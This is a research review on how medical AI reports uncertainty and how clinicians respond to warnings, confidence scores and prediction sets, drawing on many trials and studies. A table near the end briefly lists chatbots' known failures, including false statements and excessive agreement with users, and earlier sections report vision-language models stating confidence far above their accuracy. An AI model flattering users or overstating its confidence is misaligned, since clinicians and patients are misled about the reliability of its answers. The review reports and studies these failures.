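The guarantee formally assumes exchangeability, which means the 100 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new patient. For a particular group of 99 calibration patients, the share of sets that contain the truth will usually be between about 83% and 95%. A larger calibration group narrows that range.

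If new patients differ from the earlier ones, the guarantee no longer holds. When Eniolade applied 90% prediction sets to the Boston patients, only 21% to 25% contained the right answer. One model gave a single answer for each of the 97 patients, so a clinician would have seen no sign of doubt, but it was right for only 23. Labeling every patient as diseased would have been right just as often, because 23 had the disease.

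The guarantee can also fail when some diagnoses become more or less common, even if the images look the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this with tissue slides. The best remedy is to recalculate the cutoff using data from recent local patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an alternative that gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble those at the new hospital. This method relies on the relationship between the inputs and the diagnosis staying the same.

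### When 90% overall leaves a group behind

A guarantee that prediction sets will contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients overall can hold even if the rate is lower for some types of patient. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the sets contain the true diagnosis for 828 of the 900 patients in one group (92%) and 72 of the 100 in another (72%). The total is 900, which meets the target, but patients in the smaller group are three and a half times as likely to have a set that omits the true diagnosis (28% versus 8%).

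This problem is worse when the disease is rare. If 95% of patients are healthy, software that always returned the set "healthy" would exceed a 90% target while missing every sick patient. Testers should therefore report results separately for people with and without the disease.

*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found coverage below the target in several clinically important groups in US hospital data, although overall coverage met it. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of test results related to Alzheimer's disease and found too little coverage of high-risk groups in 57 of 68 checks, apparently counting a check as failed if either of two standard methods fell short. In one group of volunteers, intervals with a 90% target contained the true values for only 83% of visits by people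 with more severe dementia, though this figure is based on just 40 visits.

A developer can calculate a separate cutoff for each group, but small groups limit the coverage this can achieve. In a group with *n* calibration patients, using the largest score as the cutoff covers a new patient with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), so four patients can support only 80% coverage. A 90% target needs at least nine patients in each group, and a 95% target needs at least 19.

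Zhong and colleagues saw this problem in people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The target was 90% coverage, but a shared cutoff covered 87% of their visits and a separate cutoff for this group covered only 56%. The researchers raised the separate cutoff's coverage to 91% by making fuller use of the available patients and keeping the group's interval at least as wide as the shared one.

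If a shared cutoff is too low for one group because the model makes larger errors in that group, the group needs wider intervals, and adding more patients will not help. For the people with more severe dementia, restoring 90% coverage made the intervals about twice as wide. A clinician may find these intervals too wide to use, but the narrower ones gave a false impression of precision.

All these repairs work only for groups that someone has identified, which the patients without chest drains at first were not.

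### Choosing when to give no answer

Abstention means the system gives no answer on a case and hands it to a person. The developer sets a confidence threshold below which the system abstains. Raising the threshold usually reduces the error rate on the remaining cases but leaves more work for clinicians, as in this invented test of 1,000 cases.

| Cases answered | AI errors | Error rate on answered cases | Cases for clinicians |
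|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 800 | 40 | 5% | 200 |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |

A stricter threshold can lower an AI's error rate without reducing total errors, because clinicians must handle the cases the AI leaves unanswered. If clinicians make errors on 10% of the cases they receive, and the AI answers 800 of 1,000 cases, the AI makes 40 errors and clinicians make 20. If the AI answers only 500, it makes 10 errors and clinicians make 50. The AI's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but clinicians receive 300 more cases and the total remains 60 errors. A buyer comparing two systems should therefore compare their error rates at the same share of cases answered, and ask how well clinicians do on the rest.

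Abstention helps only if the system's confidence is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. One of Eniolade's models returned an empty set for 51 of the 97 Boston patients, which a hospital could treat as abstention. The model gave an answer for the other 46 and was wrong for 24 of them.

COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, checks each case before calculating a risk. It compares the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). If the data do not fit well enough, because tests are missing or the patient is unusual, COMPOSER outputs "indeterminate".

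COMPOSER processed more than six million time windows from hospital records. It returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of the windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of the windows from patients with sepsis. At an outside hospital, it raised 78% to 85% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. The two models also differed in other ways, so the "indeterminate" option may explain only part of the improvement. In the median patient group, COMPOSER returned "indeterminate" for every relevant window in about 1% of patients with sepsis, so it could not have warned about them.

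Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest showing why the case is indeterminate, so that a doctor who sees that laboratory results are missing can order them. They also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month, since a rise could mean that the patients or the data have changed.

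*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes COMPOSER's introduction in two emergency departments. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version, in which a language model assesses 19 possible conditions for patients whose scores fall in an uncertain middle range. This could reduce the number of cases that reach a clinician, but the language model also needs to be tested to find out when it is wrong.

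### Confidence given by language and vision models

Developers can prompt a model that answers in text to output a confidence rating, for example from 1 to 10, or they can run the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Both methods can be used with models that give no usable probability for a diagnosis, but neither is reliable without testing.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about medical images, measuring confidence by generating 20 answers to each question. All eight models were overconfident, with average confidence 19 to 34 percentage points above accuracy. One model from the Qwen3-VL family was right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 94%. Larger models in the same family were often more accurate, but their confidence was no better calibrated overall. Asking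 the models to reason step by step made little difference.

Correcting the confidence scores afterward worked much better. When medium-sized models reported their own confidence, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answer choices, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. It could not help separate right answers from wrong ones, because it didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking somewhat by adding a measure of whether an answer depended on the image.

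*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, June 2026) reports on two smaller models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, that gave their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10. On the hardest of three sets of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2-VL was right 20% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.79, so its average confidence must have been about 99%.

The researchers trained the models to report more realistic confidence. They asked each training question ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target confidence. They also repeated the questions with a black image in place of the scan, and with different wrong options. If accuracy fell without the scan, the training lowered the reported confidence by a similar amount. The average calibration error across the three sets fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for MedGemma and from 0.56 to 0.17 for Qwen2-VL.

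Lower calibration error does not always make confidence scores more useful. On the easiest set, another method gave MedGemma a lower calibration error than the new training did (0.05 versus 0.18), but a lower AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones (0.69 versus 0.93). A model that is right 70% of the time can achieve a low calibration error by reporting 70% confidence for every answer, which would not help a clinician decide which answers to check.

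Senoglu and colleagues also simulated sending low-confidence answers to a clinician. Their method caught a larger share of errors than the alternatives they tested. On the hardest questions, however, the AUC stayed close to 0.5 for both models with every method, so a clinician who reviewed only the low-confidence answers would find errors about as often as one who picked answers at random.

Both studies used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their figures may not apply to the newest products. A hospital considering one of these products can ask for the same two results on its own type of question, namely how closely confidence matches accuracy and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

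## What clinicians decide when they are shown limits

Confidence scores and warnings help patients only if they lead clinicians to better decisions. Clinicians can over-rely on an AI output by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. A warning that makes clinicians more cautious can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a good experiment measures both, as well as the share of final decisions that are correct.

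### Trust and correct decisions

Some studies ask clinicians how much they trust an AI system, but a change in trust does not show whether their decisions improved. In a hypothetical example, a tool answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A clinician who rejects its answer gives the opposite one.

| What the clinician sees | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
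|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |
| "This tool makes mistakes" on every case | 60 | 12 | 72 | 68 |
| A warning on the doubtful cases | 68 | 4 | 72 | 84 |

Both warnings reduce trust by the same amount, with clinicians following the tool 72 times instead of 88. Both also reduce over-reliance, because clinicians reject more of the tool's wrong answers. The warning on every case leads clinicians to reject 12 more right answers and four more wrong ones, so eight more patients get a wrong decision. The warning on doubtful cases leads them to reject 12 more wrong answers and four more right ones, so eight fewer patients get a wrong decision.

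Greater trust is just as hard to interpret. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. When they also saw how uncertain the AI was, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither measure shows whether they caught more of the AI's errors, and they could have missed some by trusting the AI more and reviewing faster. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the field, found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

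### The 2023 JAMA study

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested how much wrong AI advice harms diagnosis. According to The Hospitalist, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each assessed nine vignettes, or short descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure. They decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

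Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when the AI worked normally and explained its predictions. The researchers also showed clinicians predictions from models they had deliberately biased to be wrong for certain kinds of patients. These predictions cut accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but that improvement could be due to chance.

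The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations showed the AI relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a sign that the predictions were unreliable, and a clinician who noticed it could have rejected them.

However, an explanation shows only what influenced the output, so the clinician still has to work out that something is wrong. A statement of limits would have made the problem explicit, for example, "This model is unreliable in patients over 80. Do not use its output for them." The JAMA study did not test such a statement, so it is strong evidence that clinicians follow wrong predictions but only indirect evidence about whether stated limits would stop them.

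### A general description of the tool

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a model card. They surveyed 420 US family doctors and internists about an invented tool called MedAssist. Some physicians read about a 33-year-old woman who might need a referral for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and others read about one who might need an antidepressant. The researchers randomly gave each physician a five-sentence or a ten-sentence description of the tool. The longer description added where the developers had built and trained the tool, what data they had used, and its AUC.

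The extra information did not detectably change physicians' confidence, their opinion of the tool or the decision they said they would make. This suggests that adding background facts to a description has little effect when physicians decide. But those facts gave physicians no particular reason to reject the output for the patient in front of them.

The survey also could not measure over-reliance or under-reliance because the cases had no established right answer. The 420 respondents came from a pool of 10,000 physicians, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI.

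Other evidence suggests that clinicians want general information about a tool's weaknesses. Xu, Liu and Liang (2026), in *DR-LabStack*, describe interviews by Cai and colleagues with 21 pathologists who used an AI assistant for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the assistant's overall limitations and what its designers had aimed for, as well as the reasons for individual outputs. For example, a pathologist who knew that the designers wanted to miss as few cancers as possible could expect more false alarms. Cai and colleagues' study did not test whether having this information improved the pathologists' diagnoses.

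Clinicians may also be reassured when they are told nothing about an AI's limits. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment on how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, the researchers did not tell participants whether the system had been validated. They suspect that participants assumed it had been and that it made no errors.

No experiment appears to have shown clinicians a specific limit, such as "misses a third of cancers on this scanner", and then had them make decisions on cases inside and outside that limit. Such a statement could work like the warning on doubtful cases in the invented example, because a radiologist could apply it to some images and not others.

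### A warning on the case

The most direct test of warnings on individual cases comes from Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six vignettes with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had AI training and could choose whether to consult the recommendations.

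Half of the trial showed physicians the recommendations with two warnings, and the other half showed the recommendations alone. The first warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would know roughly how often to expect mistakes. The second rated the accuracy of the recommendation for that case, using a red, yellow or green traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings, and the researchers averaged them.

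Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which group each physician was in. The trial is therefore good evidence that warnings can improve reasoning on written cases, although the true benefit could be quite small.

The overall score combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it does not show how much over-reliance fell or whether physicians also rejected more good advice. Everyone in the treatment group saw both warnings, so the result also cannot show whether the benchmark figure helped or the traffic light produced the whole effect. A hospital would want to know whether the benchmark figure helps, because it is much easier to provide than a separate check on every case.

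A traffic-light display can also be wrong. Language models from different companies learn from similar text and may make the same mistake, so all three could rate a wrong diagnosis highly. A physician might then be more likely to accept the error with a green light than with no light. Before adopting such a display, a hospital should ask for the results on cases where the light was wrong.

### Confidence scores

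*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of reliance. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of them to an AI that showed whether the pills' color, shape, markings and scoring matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the probabilities the AI calculated. Each pharmacist made 100 decisions with AI help and 100 without.

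| Contents of the bottle and AI advice | Decisions per pharmacist | Correct with plain AI | Correct with uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI approves | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All decisions | 100 | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time without AI help. Both versions improved on that, but showing the uncertainty did not improve decisions overall.

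Pharmacists over-relied on the AI less with the uncertainty display, both when the AI wrongly approved a drug and when it wrongly rejected one. The evidence is weak for the most dangerous error, approving the wrong drug, because the 15 pharmacists in each group saw only two such cases each, making 30 decisions per group. The percentages correspond to seven wrong approvals with the plain AI and five with the uncertainty display.

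Showing pharmacists the AI's uncertainty increased under-reliance in the most common situation, where the AI correctly approved a drug. Those who saw the uncertainty rejected the drug 5.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for those who did not. When the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, pharmacists who saw the uncertainty were more likely to follow its advice. So the display seems to have made pharmacists more inclined to reject both right and wrong drugs, except when the AI wrongly recommended rejection.

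Lester and colleagues also report that the uncertainty display increased trust. If they had measured only trust, the display would have looked successful, even though the share of correct decisions was about one percentage point lower with it.

The balance could look worse in a real pharmacy. The AI was normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers selected cases to bring it down to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors. In practice, the AI would correctly approve the drug in nearly all cases. If the trial's rates held, pharmacists would reject about 59 of every 1,000 such prescriptions with the uncertainty display and eight with the plain one. An extra check may take little time and is much less serious than giving a patient the wrong medicine. But the average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, so the uncertainty display could add some 60 checks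 a week.

Other experiments show that confidence scores can make clinicians rely on AI more or less. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) studied 28 health professionals making decisions about breast cancer. High confidence scores increased trust but also over-reliance, and diagnostic accuracy fell. Low scores made participants agree with the AI less often and take longer to decide. A poorly calibrated score, like those of the overconfident vision models described earlier, can therefore do harm.

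Clinicians can still accept wrong answers from an AI when they are shown its uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of an AI and its uncertainty scores. They agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. The rate might have been higher without the scores, but no group saw the same predictions without them.

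Prediction sets are an alternative to confidence scores. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that a set may show more clearly than a single answer that several diagnoses fit the evidence, but notes that there is no single best way for a person to use a set. A set containing pneumonia and heart failure does not show which diagnosis is more likely or which to treat first. Trials of clinicians using conformal prediction sets are hard to find, and the closest evidence is about ordinary lists of possible diagnoses.

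### Lists, reasoning and citations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with GPT-4 in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from brief descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw, respectively, a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

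Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the single diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but both differences could be due to chance.

Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases in that format and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. In an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. That analysis used fewer cases and left out some in which AI help mattered most, so it does not rule out a benefit from the reasoning itself.

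The figures for wrong advice are more relevant to stated limits. Radiologists followed wrong advice in about 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning behind it, and in 25% or 31% when they saw a single diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. Showing the reasoning therefore did not clearly reduce over-reliance. It may have reduced under-reliance, since radiologists followed correct advice in 91% to 94% of cases with the reasoning and 81% to 90% with the single diagnosis.

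The list of five did much worse. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still chose that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. Prediction sets are also lists and may have the same effect. But GPT-4 always gave five diagnoses, whereas a prediction set grows when the model is unsure, so clinicians might learn to treat a long set as a sign of doubt.

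Citations can persuade in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a dermatology system that answers questions and cites medical sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

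Both kinds of misuse persisted despite this improvement. In 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and the system was right, but the physician did not adopt the right answer in 61 of them. In another 48, the physician was initially right and the system was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17. Physicians therefore missed more correct answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance.

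The results depended heavily on whether physicians thought the sources supported the system's answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

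Chanda and colleagues did not randomly show or hide the citations, so these figures do not prove that the citations caused the difference. Wrong answers that come with supportive-looking sources may be more convincing even without them. Still, a physician should not treat a relevant citation as a sign that the system is within its limits.

In at least one careful comparison, explanations of AI predictions in medical imaging added little to clinicians' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The last increase was not statistically significant.

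Physicians can also trust incorrect outputs and distrust correct ones in the same experiment. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares systems that show physicians their reasoning. For one system, the counts imply that 27% of the outputs physicians trusted were wrong, while 53% of those they distrusted were right. Physicians made fewer of these errors with a system whose use of tools they could check. Simply advising these physicians to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

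### Training before use

Hospitals could teach clinicians about an AI system's limits before they start using it, but the available trials provide little evidence on whether this changes decisions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

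Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Flawed recommendations lowered scores even though the physicians had 20 hours of training. But the trial had no untrained group, so the training might have prevented a larger drop.

According to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, the physicians in the later trial of warnings had also trained for at least ten hours beforehand. The warnings' 7.6-point benefit came on top of that training, which suggests that a course cannot replace a warning at the point of use.

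A general course also differs from training on a specific product. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, taught 20 Dutch radiologists about the abilities and common mistakes of an AI that looks for lung nodules on CT scans. One version of the tutorial presented three example scans, including false alarms and missed nodules. The other also asked questions and gave feedback on the answers.

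Both versions of the tutorial improved the radiologists' understanding of the system. Each radiologist then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI. They changed their estimate of the chance of cancer in 32 of 140 assessments and their advice on follow-up in 12. The number of changes did not differ significantly between the two versions.

The study had no group without a tutorial, so it cannot show whether learning about the system's mistakes changed decisions. Because all seven scans came from patients with lung cancer, it also could not test whether training prevents unnecessary follow-up in people without the disease.

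Familiarity with AI does not necessarily make physicians more cautious. In the MedAssist survey, physicians with previous exposure to AI were more likely to say that its output had contributed to their decision. Kim and colleagues did not randomize exposure and could not tell whether the greater influence was justified. A proper trial of training would randomly assign clinicians to receive it or not, then show both groups the same mix of correct and incorrect outputs.

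### Time pressure and alert fatigue

A warning that works in an experiment may fail when clinicians are busy. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* identified 11 studies in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the AI's competence. In three of these, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

Experiments often remove time pressure. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study could take as long as they wanted, and physicians in the dermatology study had to judge each citation before giving a final answer. In practice, a doctor with a full waiting room might notice a citation without ever opening the source.

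Frequent warnings also cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see many unhelpful alerts begin to dismiss them without much thought. Kim and colleagues cite a review of drug-interaction alerts in which physicians overrode about 90% or more. Some of those overrides were probably right, because a doctor may already know about an interaction and have a plan to manage it. But a clinician who is used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one.

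Automatic scope checks could easily add to this burden if doctors received every flag, because most flags are false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

### Difficulty with probabilities

Confidence labels can also confuse clinicians who read them carefully. The lung nodule system in the Dutch study labeled its predictions as low, medium or high confidence, and showed the probability that each prediction was right.

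| Confidence label | Chance that a nodule labeled malignant is malignant | Chance that a nodule labeled benign is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 94% |
| Medium | 30% | 97% |
| High | 38% | More than 99% |

A "high confidence" prediction of cancer was more likely to be wrong than right, while a "low confidence" prediction that a nodule was benign was right 94% of the time. The labels make sense for comparing cancer predictions with each other, or benign predictions with each other, but a radiologist who used them to compare a cancer prediction with a benign one could be badly misled. A clearer display would drop the word "high" from these cancer predictions and show that about four in ten nodules marked this way are cancer.

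Ewals and colleagues did not test whether radiologists misunderstood the labels. The example still shows why designers should ask clinicians what they think a confidence score means before measuring whether it changes their decisions.

### Deference and experience

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. The researchers chose the suggested categories, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

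When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. The drop was smaller but still large among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found a difference by experience among 20 breast imaging residents, who reviewed cases with risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. Advanced residents had about 91% lower odds of going along with a wrong estimate than those early in their training.

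Experienced clinicians may be prone to rejecting correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors looking for abnormal tissue in the esophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially likely to change to a wrong decision. A general warning about the AI's weaknesses might help a new doctor who accepts too much of its advice, but it could make an experienced one more likely to reject good advice. Trials should therefore report the effects of warnings separately by experience level.

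### From vignettes to practice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which no patient's care depended on the answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of diagnostic support from language models have used written vignettes or structured tasks. A vignette presents the relevant facts together, whereas a doctor on a ward has to collect them but can also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague.

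The experiments also contain far more AI errors than most clinicians would encounter. In the two Pakistani trials, the AI was wrong in half of the vignettes given to participants who received flawed advice, and it was wrong in 21% of the pharmacists' cases. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 readings, pathologists adopted the error and did worse as a result.

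That trial compared AI assistance with no assistance, so it did not test a statement of limits. It does show that over-reliance can do little total harm when errors are rare. But the figure of 12 may understate how much pathologists deferred to the AI, because the AI's errors could have fallen on difficult cases that the pathologists would have misread anyway.

Researchers plant errors in these trials because real ones are rare. Suppose clinicians normally follow 30% of wrong outputs, and a warning reduces this to 15%. A trial would need about 120 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI is wrong 2.3% of the time, each group would need more than 5,000 cases to include that many errors. Planting errors greatly reduces the number of cases needed, but participants who keep seeing mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

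Warnings may have a larger or smaller effect in practice than in vignettes. Clinicians might take more care with a real patient, but they might also stop noticing a traffic light after seeing it every day for six months. The physicians in Pakistan saw it on only six cases. Vignettes are most useful for discarding designs that fail even under favorable conditions and for showing how clinicians misread a display.

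No randomized trial in routine care appears to have tested whether telling clinicians about an AI system's limits, or showing them its uncertainty on individual cases, changes their decisions or their patients' outcomes. Hospitals have used COMPOSER, the sepsis model that can return "indeterminate", but evaluations of the whole system cannot isolate the effect of that output.

A hospital network could test how scope warnings affect clinicians' decisions by randomly choosing which departments see a warning with the AI output and which see the output alone. Reviewers would later determine which outputs were right, then count how often clinicians in each group followed wrong outputs and rejected right ones. Pooling data from several hospitals would provide enough AI errors to study without planting any in real patients' records.

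## General-purpose chatbots in clinical use

A scope warning works only if the software has a defined scope. A mammography system takes four images and returns a score, so testers can list the machines and patients they tested it on. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept almost any question from almost anyone, and many of those questions are medical. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu et al., 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used such a tool for health information or advice in the past year.

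### Why tests for single-task devices fit poorly

Testers usually check a device on a representative sample of the inputs it will receive. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The same chatbot might summarize a discharge letter and suggest a drug dose. Its error rates on those tasks could differ greatly, in which case an average would not accurately describe its performance on either.

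The wording of a question can also affect whether a chatbot's answer is safe. A patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a blood thinner, has already named the two drugs that together raise the risk of bleeding. Another patient on warfarin may ask only how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee. To answer the second patient safely, the chatbot has to ask about other medicines, and a test that used only the first question would not show whether it does. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question on different occasions.

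Developers replace their models within months, and a company that builds a medical product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software cleared, describes its earlier proposal to rerun a fixed test every night. This could catch an unannounced model change that affects the tested tasks, but might miss one that affects only other tasks.

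One solution is to narrow what the chatbot can do. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation with an underlying fixed protocol. The maker can test such a protocol much like older software. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's clearance, but regulated examples are rare either way.

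### What developers publish about health

Developers describe their models in system cards, which are long reports on tests and risks. They also publish scores on health benchmarks and set rules for users in usage policies and terms of service.

The documents for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, show how far this material is from a clinical label. The system card reported a score of 46.2% on the hardest part of HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer to each conversation, such as advising emergency care, and a language model used them to award or deduct points. OpenAI has since released newer models, most recently GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figures are out of date.

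An answer can lose points for leaving out useful detail, or earn most of its points and still contain a dangerous mistake. A score of 46.2% therefore does not mean that 54% of the answers were wrong, and a clinician cannot work out from it how often the model misses an emergency.

| Clinical label field | What OpenAI's 2025 documents stated | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | General assistance; the service terms excluded diagnosis and treatment | The health tasks and users for which OpenAI offered the model |
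| Patients | Test conversations involving both the public and health professionals | Results by age, pregnancy or medical condition |
| Contraindications | No tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement | Specific uses in which acting on the output does more harm than good |
| Performance | Points on a health benchmark | Error rates for particular clinical decisions |
| Known failures | General problems, such as false statements and excessive agreement with the user | How often each problem occurs in a given clinical task |
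| Version | Model names and release date | A way for ChatGPT users to tell which model's results applied, since the app switched between models automatically |

Other developers set limits in their terms of use. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required businesses to have a qualified professional review Claude's medical guidance before passing it to consumers. Google's 2025 terms for companies building on Gemini barred its use in clinical practice.

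Developers' rules against clinical use look like contraindications, but they are not based on evidence that particular uses cause harm. A ban on all clinical use covers both summarizing a letter and choosing a chemotherapy dose, so it cannot help a doctor tell which task is safer. The ban may protect the developer in a lawsuit, but doctors can easily ignore it if the chatbot still answers medical questions.

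### Disclaimers in the answers

Chatbots used to add their own warnings more often. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, gave models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, then searched the answers for disclaimers, such as a statement that the AI cannot replace a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

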